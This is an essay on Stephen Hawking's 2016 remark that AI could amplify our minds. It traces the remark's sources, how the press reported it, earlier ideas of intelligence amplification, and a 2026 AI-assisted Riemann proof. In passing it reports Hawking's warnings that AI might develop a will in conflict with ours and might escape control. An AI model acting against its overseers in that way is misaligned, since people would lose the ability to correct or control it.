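# Stephen Hawking's line "when our own minds are amplified by AI"

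## What Hawking said in Cambridge in October 2016, and how it was reported

On 19 October 2016, the physicist Stephen Hawking gave a short speech in Cambridge to open the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a new institute for research on the effects of artificial intelligence (AI). "We cannot predict what we might achieve," he said, "when our own minds are amplified by AI" (*LCFI Launch*, 2016, the Centre's transcript). The line comes from the hopeful half of the speech. In the other half, Hawking listed what might go wrong, ending with a machine whose will conflicts with ours.

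Hawking, who died in 2018, worked at Cambridge on black holes and the origin of the universe, and reached a very wide public with *A Brief History of Time*. From 2014 he also spoke publicly about the risks of AI. The remark that established his reputation on the subject came in a BBC interview in December 2014, prompted by a question about his voice. Hawking had the paralysing disease ALS and spoke through a synthesiser. Live Science's *Stephen Hawking* explains that he had recently begun to use a system, partly developed by the British company Swiftkey, that learned how he thought and suggested his next word.

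Hawking was answering a question about the AI he used every day. In the fuller quotation in AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), he said the "primitive forms" already in existence had "proved very useful". But he warned that full AI, roughly a machine with the whole range of human intelligence, "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself faster and faster while slow biological evolution held people back. In BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*, Swiftkey's co-founder Ben Medlock welcomed the warning but doubted the timetable, and advised taking any talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt".

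### The Centre

Cambridge had announced the Centre almost a year before it opened. In December 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) reported a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, and presented the Centre as a response to the trust's call for "bold, disruptive thinking". Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who had helped develop the proposal, wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* that the money was to last ten years. The philosopher Huw Price and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani would lead the Centre from Cambridge. Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, would run the other branches.

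The plan for the new centre grew out of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which works on threats to human survival. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted the new centre to focus on the safe long-term development of AI but also to cover nearer problems such as autonomous weapons. The launch emphasised opportunity as much as danger. The Long and Short's *Every aspect of our lives will be transformed* (2016) quoted the new centre's stated aim of ensuring that people "make the best of the opportunities of artificial intelligence". Its opening programme had seven projects over three years. Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking hailed a new AI research centre* listed several, including the regulation of autonomous weapons and the "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving a machine goals that match human ones. The director, Stephen Cave, told the site that the core team had about 15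 people and that he expected to recruit about 12 postdoctoral researchers in the first year.

The Centre is now one of three research centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Another is the centre on existential risk that it grew out of.

### The launch speech

The speech is about 400 words long. Hawking opened by joking that people spend a great deal of time studying history, which is "mostly the history of stupidity", so it was a welcome change to see some of them study the future of intelligence. He then said that everything civilisation has achieved is a product of human intelligence, and gave examples from fire and farming to the understanding of the cosmos. Much of the rest of the speech depends on this claim. If intelligence produced every past gain, more of it should bring further gains, though Hawking left the audience to draw that inference.

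Hawking stated, without arguing for it, his belief that there is "no deep difference" between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve. He concluded that computers can, "in theory", emulate human intelligence and exceed it. He cited self-driving cars and a computer's victory at Go, the board game at which a program from Google's DeepMind had beaten a human champion earlier that year, as signs of progress. He said that investment was enormous and that the achievements so far would "surely pale against what the coming decades will bring".

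The hopeful paragraph comes next, and Hawking committed himself much further in some of its six sentences than in others. He began by calling the potential benefits of creating intelligence "huge". The amplification sentence, which follows, admits ignorance as well as expressing hope. He then said that "perhaps" the tools of the new technological revolution would let people undo "some of the damage" that industrialisation did to the natural world. He added that "surely we will aim" to eradicate disease and poverty, which forecasts what people will attempt but leaves open whether they will succeed. Only the fifth sentence, "Every aspect of our lives will be transformed", is a flat prediction. Although it appears among the benefits, its wording doesn't limit the transformation to good changes. Hawking ended the paragraph by saying that "success in creating AI" could be the "biggest event" civilisation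 has ever seen.

Hawking's paragraph opens with "creating intelligence" and closes with "creating AI", both of which mean making a new mind or something like one. In between, he spoke of enlarging minds that already exist, but he did not explain how the one leads to the other.

Hawking then warned that the biggest event in the history of civilisation could also be the last, unless we learn to avoid the risks. He said AI *will* bring powerful autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many" and great disruption to the economy, and that further off it *could* develop a hostile "will of its own". He gave the benefits more room than the dangers, some 90 words against 65, but he qualified nearly all of them with "perhaps", "might" or "aim" and was surer of the nearer dangers.

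Hawking then said, in the line that most people quote, that powerful AI will prove "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and that "we do not yet know which". Read literally, this rules out any outcome in between. He used it as a reason for research. He recalled that in 2014 he "and a few others" had called for more work on the subject, most likely referring to the 2014 newspaper article he wrote with Russell and two physicists. He was glad "that someone was listening to me", called the Centre's work crucial to our civilisation and our species, and wished its researchers luck.

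### Margaret Boden's doubts

Margaret Boden, who also spoke that evening, was much less convinced. She was a member of the Centre's advisory board and had studied AI for more than fifty years. The University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025) describes a career that combined psychology, philosophy and computer science and helped to found the study of creativity in computers. In her statement for the launch, Boden called AI "hugely exciting", useful in tackling social problems and fruitful for the sciences of mind and life, but she also warned of its "limitations, which present grave dangers given uncritical use".

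Boden saw the danger in what AI cannot do and in people's failure to notice it. The last danger on Hawking's list is nearly the reverse, since it requires a machine capable enough to oppose us. This distinction is easy to miss in Guihaire's (2016) report for the news agency AFP, *Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub*, which reported Boden as saying that the technology presents grave dangers when "misused" but left out its limitations.

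Boden spoke more plainly to the reporter for the BBC's *Stephen Hawking*, whose headline continues "will AI kill or save humankind?" She was worried about the enthusiasm that already existed, especially in Japan, for using robots to look after the old and the sick. She thought society would need to consider whether such care dehumanises people, and said, "I'm scared of that." She did not expect robots to replace people in work that calls for empathy. She was not worried about imminent extinction, and she doubted that AI was advancing as fast as Hawking described. The reporter evidently agreed, and judged questions about robot care "rather more urgent than the threat from some future Terminator".

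### What the press did with the hopeful half

Reporters had the "best or worst" line before Hawking gave the speech. The University of Cambridge (2016) printed it in a notice of 18 October, the day before the launch, and the announcement of December 2015 had already quoted him in almost the same words. Neither notice mentions amplified minds. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence later put the same line on its home page, where it appeared in 2025 without any of the hopeful paragraph.

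Cambridge's own report of the evening included the amplification sentence but changed the order of Hawking's remarks. University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* begins with his warning that the creation of AI could be the last event in our history, then lists weapons and oppression, and only afterwards gives his hopes for amplified minds. In the hall, Hawking had spoken of the hopes first and then qualified them with the dangers, whereas the report presents the hopes as a response to the dangers. The university printed the full transcript at the bottom of the same page, so readers could check the original order.

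The Guardian ran its report under a "best or worst" headline and quoted almost all of the hopeful paragraph, and other outlets repeated the quotation. Silicon UK's *Stephen Hawking*, which drew on the Guardian, included all six sentences. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking*, by Chacksfield, also included all six, slightly trimmed and with Chacksfield's own remarks in between.

The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* quoted the same paragraph much less accurately. It replaced the amplification sentence, in which Hawking said that nobody could predict the results, with three dots after the word "huge". It also dropped "Perhaps" without marking the cut, which turned Hawking's guess into a promise that "we will be able to undo some of the damage". A day after the speech, AI Business' *Stephen Hawking* (2016) copied the passage from The Independent and left out the three dots as well, so its readers could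 not tell that anything was missing.

Paraphrases also distorted what Hawking said. He had hoped to repair some of the harm to nature, which the BBC changed to "the conquest of climate change", a narrower but far more ambitious goal. He had said that people would aim to end disease and poverty, but the Daily Telegraph reported him as saying that the technology "promised to bring great benefits" of this kind. Picciano reproduced the Telegraph's report in *Stephen Hawking Issues Warning About Artificial Intelligence!*, and the NZ Herald also ran it. The Irish Examiner's *Hawking warns AI could be either the best or worst thing* kept the aim but omitted the amplification sentence.

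Guihaire's AFP report omitted Hawking's reference to our own minds and reported only his saying that one could not predict what AI might achieve. It also included a remark from Cave, the Centre's director, that comes closer to the idea of amplification than anything else in the coverage. Cave said we need not see AI as "replacing us" but can see it as "enhancing us", because better evidence and insights would lead to better decisions.

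Headlines are another matter, since an editor has room for only one idea. A handful from the days around the speech cannot stand for the press as a whole, but they do show how many choices there were:

- The University of Cambridge and the BBC put both halves into theirs.
- The Independent took the danger: AI "could be the greatest disaster in human history".
- Press Trust of India's *AI may be humanity's greatest disaster* (2016) and Shortlist's *Stephen Hawking believes A.I. could be the worst thing to happen* did the same.
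- The Long and Short took its headline from the hopeful paragraph.
- VICE News' *Even Stephen Hawking is unsure about what AI means for us* led with the uncertainty.
- AFP's headline simply announced the opening.

Editors supplied the word "disaster", which Hawking did not use in the speech. The tone of a headline is also a poor guide to the text below it. The Press Trust of India and Shortlist both quoted the amplification sentence in full beneath alarming headlines, while the BBC, whose headline was even-handed, left the sentence out.

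In a blog post that week, *The Hawking recursion*, the AI writer Calum Chace (2016) blamed the gloomy coverage on the ordinary habits of journalism, in which "good news is no news". He recalled that Hawking's earlier remarks had filled the papers with pictures of the Terminator for about a year. Chace thought the remarks themselves were important, but he complained that unreasonable fear makes sensible AI researchers cringe, and that they may then understate the real risks or stop talking about them.

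Not all the coverage was gloomy, however. The British and American editions of the International Business Times interpreted the speech in opposite ways. IBTimes UK's *Stephen Hawking is really worried about artificial intelligence* put it at the top of a list of his warnings since 2014. The American edition called him "far more optimistic" than before, and strengthened that impression by misquoting "biggest event" as "greatest event". Silicon UK wrote that he "seems to have mellowed".

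There is little sign that Hawking had changed his mind. He praised existing AI in the same BBC interview that made him famous for warning that full AI could end the human race, and he was saying "best or worst" by 2015 at the latest. A version of the amplification sentence had appeared in the 2014 article, months before that interview.

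## Where the sentence came from and where Hawking used it again

The amplification sentence has two wordings. In the older one, which Hawking published with three other scientists in 2014, AI enlarges "this intelligence", meaning human intelligence in general. The earliest known use of the newer one, about "our own minds", is in the launch speech. Hawking signed an open letter containing the older wording in January 2015, and he used the newer one in a video talk to a Lisbon conference in November 2017. Both wordings appear in his video talk for a Beijing conference in April 2017 and in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, the book that colleagues and family completed from his archive and published in October 2018, seven months after his death.

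| Date | Occasion | Named authors | What AI enlarges | Benefits that follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2014 | Article in the Huffington Post and The Independent | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark, Wilczek | "this intelligence" | An end to war, disease and poverty |
| January 2015 | Open letter | None; thousands signed | "this intelligence" | An end to disease and poverty |
| 19 October 2016 | Launch speech | Hawking | "our own minds" | Repair of industrial damage to nature; an attempt to end disease and poverty |
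| 27 April 2017 | Beijing talk | Hawking | Both | Older wording: an end to disease and poverty. Newer: repair of nature |
| 6 November 2017 | Lisbon talk | Hawking | "our own minds" | As in the launch speech |
| October 2018 | The 2018 book, chapter 9 | Hawking | Both | Older wording: an end to disease and poverty. Newer: a better human life |

### The 2014 article

The film *Transcendence*, with Johnny Depp and Morgan Freeman, prompted the article when it opened in April 2014. Hawking wrote the piece with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who later headed one of the Centre's branches, and two MIT physicists, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. They argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be our worst mistake ever. The Huffington Post ran it as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), and a blogger had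 copied it by 22 April. The Independent followed on 1 May, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's repost.

In The Independent, Hawking and his co-authors called the potential benefits "huge" and said that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. They wrote that nobody can foresee what people might accomplish "when this intelligence is magnified by the tools that AI may provide", and added that ending "war, disease, and poverty would be high on anyone's list". They were describing what people would want, without saying that AI could deliver it.

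Hawking took much of the 2016 launch speech from the same 2014 article, including its points about rapid progress and heavy investment, the "biggest event" that might also be the last, and the "best or worst" contrast. He updated the examples, replacing a computer's win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with the win at Go. He also changed how sure he sounded. Theעclaim that achievements so far would pale beside those to come went from "probably" to "surely", while success in creating AI went from something that "would" be the biggest event in history to something that "could" be.

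The idea for the article seems to have come from Tegmark's circle. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) recalls brainstorming meetings at his house in early 2014 for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he was founding with others to steer powerful technologies towards good ends. The group turned its highest-rated ideas into projects, starting with the article. It had appeared in both outlets by 23 May, when the founders celebrated the institute's incorporation. Tegmark does not say who drafted the sentence.

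Hawking's name was the most prominent from the start. The Independent named only him in its headline, although the line underneath mentioned "a group of leading scientists". In a notice of 6 May, the University of Cambridge (2014) named all four authors and described the article as a call for more research on the possible risks of AI. That description matches the call for research that Hawking recalled at the launch.

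### The 2015 open letter

Eight months later the institute released its own letter, which asked researchers to work on making AI beneficial as well as more capable. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) page keeps the older wording, except that it has "the tools AI may provide" where The Independent has "the tools that AI may provide". The Huffington Post text, the Beijing talk and the 2018 book also leave out "that". The later versions therefore probably come from the Huffington Post text, or from an earlier draft of it, rather than from the text in The Independent.

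The end of the sentence changed much more. The letter dropped war, which never returned in later versions. The eradication of disease and poverty, formerly "high on anyone's list", became "not unfathomable", which turned a wish into a very cautious claim about what is possible. The letter gives no reason for leaving out war. One guess is that it was the hardest of the three promises to ask thousands of AI researchers to sign.

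The Cambridge centre on existential risk (CSER) published the letter on 11 January 2015 as *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), although the institute's page with the same text is dated 28 October. Just over 70 researchers had signed by the time of CSER's publication, and Hawking later dated the letter to January. *AI Magazine* reported nearly 7,000 signatures when it reprinted the letter in its winter 2015 issue. Either date falls between the article and the launch speech, so the order of the versions is not in doubt.

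Hawking was one of many who signed the letter. Other signatories included Russell, Huw Price, Nick Bostrom and Murray Shanahan, who all went on to lead parts of the Centre, and Margaret Boden, who was much less convinced than Hawking at the launch. People who sign a letter do not necessarily agree with every clause, but several of the Centre's leading figures had signed the letter containing the older version of the sentence 21 months before Hawking gave the newer version.

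### From "this intelligence" to "our own minds"

Hawking may have changed the wording at first just to fix the grammar. In the article and the letter, the statement that civilisation is a product of human intelligence comes immediately before the amplification sentence, and "this intelligence" refers back to it. For the launch speech, Hawking moved that statement close to the beginning. The amplification sentence now followed words about the benefits of "creating intelligence", so his audience would have taken "this intelligence" to mean the artificial kind. "Our own minds" avoids that confusion. It also makes the claim more personal, whether or not he intended that.

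Hawking moved the word "tools" into the next sentence, which says that "the tools of this new technological revolution" might help undo the harm that industry has done to nature. Neither the article nor the letter contains that hope. He also changed the wording about disease and poverty again. Ending them had been "not unfathomable", and now "surely we will aim" to eradicate them.

### Beijing, Sydney and Lisbon

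In April 2017 the organisers of the Global Mobile Internet Conference, a technology industry event, travelled to Britain to meet Hawking. He made a video address for their Beijing conference and answered eight questions from Chinese scientists, business people and internet users. The portal China.com gave the talk's English title as "Guiding AI to Benefit Humanity and the Environment" in *GMIC北京2017霍金教授演讲* (2017).

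The Chinese science site Zhishi Fenzi published the full English text beside a translation in *霍金最新演讲* ("Hawking's latest speech", 2017). The English looks like the script for his voice synthesiser rather than a listener's notes. Some years are spelled out, and "lives" twice appears as "lyves", presumably so the synthesiser would pronounce it correctly.

Hawking built the talk largely out of earlier texts. One paragraph reproduces the 2015 letter's version of the sentence almost unchanged. The launch speech's version appears four paragraphs later, with the repair of nature and "Every aspect of our lives will be transformed" but without the line on disease and poverty. He then described the Centre and repeated the hope for nature and the prediction about our lives. Chinese readers would hardly have noticed the two forms of the amplification sentence, because the translator used the same verb,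 *fangda* ("enlarge"), for both "magnified" and "amplified". The translator also turned "our own minds" into "our thoughts".

The rest of the talk is less hopeful than the sentence. Hawking said that others expect people to control the pace of technology for a fairly long time, and expect AI to realise its potential to solve many of the world's problems. "I am not so sure," he added, though he later called himself "at heart an optimist". At the end, a questioner asked whether humanity might die out from causes of its own making. Hawking's list included war, disease and climate change. He thought people had the power to solve all of these but had not done so. He did not mention AI in his answer.

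The organisers showed the video again at their Sydney conference later that year. Computerworld's reporter quoted both wordings and correctly credited the newer one to Hawking and the older one to the 2015 open letter.

On 6 November 2017 Hawking spoke, again by video, at the opening night of the Web Summit in Lisbon. Startup Reporter's *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote at Web Summit Opening Night* (2017) put the audience at 15,000 and said that Feedzai, a company that uses AI to prevent fraud, had invited him. The hopeful passage is nearly word for word the one from Cambridge, except that "And surely we will aim" became "We will aim". The change makes little difference, since both versions present the end of disease and poverty only as an aim.

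Reporters disagreed about a more important word. IBTimes UK quoted Hawking as saying that effective AI "will be" either the biggest event in civilisation's history or the worst. Detrick's Fortune article, *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All* (2017), has "could be". "Could" is more likely to be right, since Hawking had used it in both Cambridge and Beijing. But Detrick also wrote that, according to Hawking, AI could eradicate disease and end poverty, whereas in the passage Hawking said only that people would try.

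### The 2018 book

Much of *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, by Hawking (2018), sounds familiar because it draws on answers he had already given. According to the publisher's note, business leaders, politicians and members of the public regularly asked him about the large questions of the day, and he kept an "enormous personal archive" of his answers in speeches, interviews and essays. He was still working on the book when he died, and his academic colleagues, family and estate completed it. Reusing old answers was also practical for Hawking, who had to choose his words through a computer. The physicist Kip Thorne, a friend of more than fifty years, wrote in the introduction that the answers to four of the ten questions, including the one about AI, "cannot possibly be rooted solidly in his science", though he still found wisdom in them.

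Chapter 9, "Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?", follows the Beijing talk closely and adds passages from the 2014 article. It includes two wordings of the amplification sentence, several pages apart. Hawking had already used both in Beijing, so the repetition predates the editing done after his death.

The book reuses the older wording but drops the statement about civilisation that introduced it. The preceding sentence is now about AI research and its impact on society, so "this intelligence" has nothing human to refer to. The book also calls the end of disease and poverty "possible", where the older wording was "not unfathomable". Soon afterwards, a sentence that is not in the Beijing talk uses a third verb, saying that AI used as a toolkit "can augment our existing intelligence". Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018) reported that the science writer Michael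 Brooks quoted that line in a review as an example of Hawking's "curiously prosaic" observations on the subject.

The text around the newer wording is different too. Just before it is a prediction that AI will "permeate every aspect of our society". Hawking first made this prediction in Beijing, about technology in general, when a user of the social network Weibo asked what would drive the next great change. After the newer wording, a vaguer hope that the new tools can "make human life better", with medical devices as the first example, replaces the hope of undoing damage to nature. The hope for nature still appears earlier in the chapter, in the paragraph on the Centre.

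The chapter does not seem to include "Every aspect of our lives will be transformed", the only unqualified prediction in the hopeful half of the launch speech. The most likely reason is that the phrase from the Beijing answers had made it redundant. We can't conclude that Hawking had changed his mind, because nobody has shown whether he or his editors made the cut. Another change made the book more hopeful. In 2014 the four authors wrote that AI might bring "both great wealth and great dislocation", but in the corresponding sentence of chapter 9 it may bring "great prosperity and equality".

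Newspapers were more interested in the warnings. The Washington Times (2018), using extracts from the Sunday Times, presented the book as a message from beyond the grave that intelligent machines would soon rule, and quoted the line about AI with a "will of its own". In September 2022 the text on AI came out again in a short paperback, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* (2022), which also covers the search for intelligent life elsewhere. The wording comes from the 2018 book, so a quotation dated 2022 is not a later statement by Hawking.

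### Whose line it is

Hawking said the amplification sentence in Cambridge, in the launch speech of 19 October 2016, and again in Lisbon in November 2017. The Cambridge speech is the best reference for the phrase "our own minds", which occurs only in texts under Hawking's name. The underlying idea, that nobody can foresee what people will do once AI has enlarged human intelligence, belongs to all four signatories of the 2014 article. Tegmark and Russell also worked on the research agenda that accompanied the 2015 open letter, so either could have drafted the original sentence just as easily as Hawking.

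Others have often repeated Hawking's hopes for AI without his wording. When he died in March 2018, Fortune (2018) recalled his view that AI could help get rid of disease and poverty and "reverse climate change damage". Like the BBC in 2016, Fortune narrowed his hope for nature to the climate.

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whose summary uses Hawking's verb. It contrasts a future in which companies replace people in ever more roles with one in which "trustworthy AI amplifies human potential". The institute's first project had been the article in which Hawking and his co-authors wrote of magnified intelligence. But the summary does not mention him, and "amplify" is too common a word to prove that the institute took it from him.

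## What it means for AI to amplify our own minds

Hawking did not define "amplified". The most natural meaning is that AI raises what a person can think or do while that person still does part of the thinking. AI replaces a person's thinking when it does the thinking itself, so that the result no longer depends on the person's ability. For example, a program amplifies a student's thinking if it finds the weak step in a proof she wrote, but replaces it if it writes the whole proof for her. The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 draws the same contrast, though it is mainly about people's roles in society.

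A brain–computer interface connects a person to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Whether it amplifies or replaces thinking depends on what the computer does.

### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

The idea of amplifying intelligence is sixty years older than the launch speech. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things, W. Ross Ashby (1956) defined an amplifier as a device that takes in a little of something and gives out a lot. Usually the input only controls the flow from a larger supply, as when a crane driver moves a lever and the engine lifts the load. Ashby joked that a child can move heavy loads in the same way, "because his father is willing to lift them for him". A crane designer will therefore deny that any real amplification takes place, while the man who needs his ships loaded will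 find it very real, and Ashby thought both were right.

He then applied this to control. Suppose a water bath needs its temperature corrected 100 times a day, and each correction is a choice between warmer and cooler. That makes 36,500 bits of choice a year. If someone can build a thermostat with only 1,000 bits of choice, the builder gets back about 36 times as much control in a year as he put in. Ashby suggested that solving a problem is "largely, perhaps entirely" a matter of selecting the right answer from the possible ones. He concluded that intellectual power can be amplified because selection can. He wondered whether people could build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society, which is close to Hawking's hope about disease and poverty.

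Ashby used "amplification" more broadly than we do here. The father does all the lifting and the thermostat does all the correcting, so much of what Ashby called amplification would count as replacement. He also assumes that someone has already posed the problem, which is often the hard part.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He distinguished this from older machines that extended the human arm or eye, and from automation, where the remaining people do whatever the engineers failed to automate. When he tracked his own working hours in 1957, he found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs.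 He was the only subject, but he feared that his experience might be typical.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to amplify human thinking forever. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would need until 1980 to do much militarily significant thinking by themselves. By his reckoning, that left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", but that they should be the most creative years in history.

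Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave the fullest definition in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He meant increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as he needs to, and solve it. That could mean finding quicker or better solutions, or solving problems that had seemed insoluble. The means included language, methods and training as well as machines. Engelbart at first rejected the term "intelligence amplifier", which he credited to Ashby, because he didn't plan to make anyone cleverer. He accepted it after deciding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a trained person and his tools. On this view, Hawking's "our own minds" is slightly inaccurate, because the system becomes more capable without the mind itself changing.

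### Hawking's argument

In the launch speech, Hawking gave a short argument for expecting so much from AI. Put as a series of steps, it runs like this:

1. Everything our civilisation has achieved is a product of human intelligence.
2. There is no deep difference between what a brain can achieve and what a computer can achieve.
3. So computers can, in theory, match human intelligence and exceed it.
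4. So the potential benefits of creating intelligence are huge.

The amplification sentence comes straight after the fourth step.

Step 2 covers only computers that match people. To conclude that computers can exceed them, Hawking also needs the premise that physics allows better thinkers than the human brain. In the 2018 book, he points out that no physical law prevents particles from performing more advanced computations than they do in human brains. He also argues there for step 2 itself. He sees no significant difference between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer computes, and he thinks evolution implies that there can be no qualitative difference between the worm's brain and ours. The inference from evolution is weak, because many small changes can add up to a difference in kind. Someone who rejects it could still accept step 2 on other grounds, such as the view that a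 brain is a physical system that a computer could in principle simulate.

The inference to step 4 needs more support. People used their intelligence to master fire and farming because they wanted to be warm and fed. A machine's intelligence will benefit us as much only if the machine works towards what we want.

The four steps also don't establish the amplification sentence, which is about what people themselves might achieve. The steps are about machines that equal or surpass people, so someone could accept all four and still expect people to end up as spectators.

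AI could surpass us and still be our tool, just as a crane is far stronger than its driver and still puts the load where the driver wants it. "We" would then achieve whatever our machines achieved on our behalf. Hawking seems to have had something like this in mind in the book, where he wrote of AI "used as a toolkit".

But the reply assumes that people stay in control. The machines must keep to the aims people give them, and people must be able to tell whether the machines have done so. A crane driver can see where the load is, but someone who needs a superior intelligence to devise an economic policy may be unable to check the answer. Later in the same speech, Hawking warned that AI could develop a will "in conflict with ours", and in the book he wrote that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". He also feared that a few people would use AI to oppress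 the many, in which case those few would control the machines and most of "us" would still achieve nothing with them.

Even if people stay in control of AI, the reply covers only half of Hawking's sentence. A king with brilliant ministers can achieve a great deal without becoming any wiser. Similarly, if AI does the thinking and people choose the goals, "what we might achieve" still fits, but "our own minds are amplified" is true only figuratively.

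### Hawking's own computer

Hawking used a clearer example of amplification every day, which was his word-predicting software. After he lost his speech he could still do physics, but he could express his thoughts only very slowly. According to The Conversation, he came to control the software with a single muscle in his right cheek, and it drew on his own books, articles and lecture scripts. If he selected "the", it offered "black", then "hole". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he was looking forward to writing much faster with the version that Intel and Swiftkey built for him in 2014.

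The system easily fits the definition. Hawking decided what to say and could ignore any suggestion. Without the system, he would have had the same thoughts but expressed fewer of them. Engelbart had observed that a person affects the world almost entirely through "limited motor channels", meaning speech and movement. Hawking's were about as limited as they can be, so a small amount of AI made a large difference.

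Yet the program did little for Hawking's thinking. It could save him the effort of spelling out "black hole", but it couldn't add to his knowledge of black holes. The launch speech is about something more ambitious, and his case supports it only by showing that AI can make one person more capable without taking over his work.

### Brain–computer interfaces in the 2018 book

In the book, the amplification sentence comes between two different descriptions of how AI might help. Just before it, Hawking expects AI to be "intelligently supporting and advising us" in healthcare, work, education and science, help that would need only a screen. Just after it, he says researchers are developing AI that would help reverse paralysis after spinal-cord injuries. Chip implants and wireless links between brain and body would let people control their movements with their thoughts.

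He then says he believes brain–computer interfaces are the future of communication. He compares electrodes on the skull, which are like "looking through frosted glass", with implants, which work better but risk infection. If we can connect a brain to the internet, he writes, "it will have all of Wikipedia as its resource".

In the paralysis example, the patient regains an ability that most people already have. That would matter enormously to the patient, but it's closer to Hawking's speech system than to a mind with new powers. The Wikipedia example does concern thinking, though anyone with a phone already has Wikipedia. A direct connection might make looking things up faster, and Licklider's 85 per cent suggests that this would help a good deal. It would not by itself make an article on quantum field theory any easier to understand. And if the computer simply delivered finished conclusions,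 it would be replacing the person's thinking, and he might mistake those conclusions for his own thoughts.

Hawking did not mention brain–computer interfaces in the launch speech, so nothing there suggests that "amplified" means implants. Readers who know the line from the book may still take it that way.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude. This is a much harder test of the idea of amplification than a word predictor, because both Alpöge and Claude did advanced mathematics.

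*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had them combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simpler "toy" problem, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real one. At that point Claude began to leave him "in awe". For example, Claude suggested chaining together about √X theta lifts for a sum of length X. Theta lifts are operations that carry highly symmetrical functions from one mathematical setting to another. Alpöge wrote that there were dozens of such moments and that near the finish line "Claude far outpaced me".

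At first, the project was clearly amplification. Alpöge chose the direction and supplied important ideas, and Claude let him go much further than he could have gone alone. By the end, Claude was doing most of the mathematics, and Alpöge says he released the proof before he had mastered much of the theory around it. The Future of Life Institute's contrast between amplifying and replacing people doesn't fit this case well, because the project moved from one towards the other within about six weeks. There was also no control group, so this one success can't show how far Claude would have got without Alpöge, or with a less able mathematician.

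In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than as an ordinary paper. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports running a full set of computer checks, which finished the next day without errors. People could therefore be sure that a machine had done what they asked, even where they could not follow how, but most of what Hawking hoped for, such as an end to poverty, cannot be checked this way.

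People could be certain of the proof well before they understood it. Rubinstein, a mathematician at Waterloo in Canada, also began a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

Ten weeks before the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. In their statement, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI could solve major problems. A famous problem used to be a good test of understanding because nobody could solve one without new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing, simplifying and teaching. If AI supplies the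 solution directly, mathematicians may get the answer without the new ideas or the years of discussion. The medallists also worried about training, since years of work on problems have taught people to ask new questions as well as answer old ones. They still thought AI could enhance and accelerate "genuine mathematical study".

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the objections "will not age well". He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but said that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Interpreting what an AI produces might take many mathematicians working together, which he did not see as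 necessarily a fault.

Nguyen is right that understanding can be spread over many people, but his comparison is weaker than he suggests. People wrote the original classification, so each part had an author who could explain it. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, nobody could explain parts of it. Nguyen's village does seem to be forming, though, and Rubinstein's use of AI to write the guide suggests that AI can also help people catch up.

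The medallists' distinction is the important one for Hawking's sentence. If we judge by what "we" achieved, the proof is about as good an example as he could have wished for. But whether it enlarged "our own minds" depends on how much of it mathematicians come to understand.

### Measuring amplification

Researchers can test for amplification by measuring how well people do a task alone, how well AI does it alone, and how well they do it together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had made all three measurements. The paper defines augmentation as the pair doing better than the person alone, and synergy as the pair doing better than either alone.

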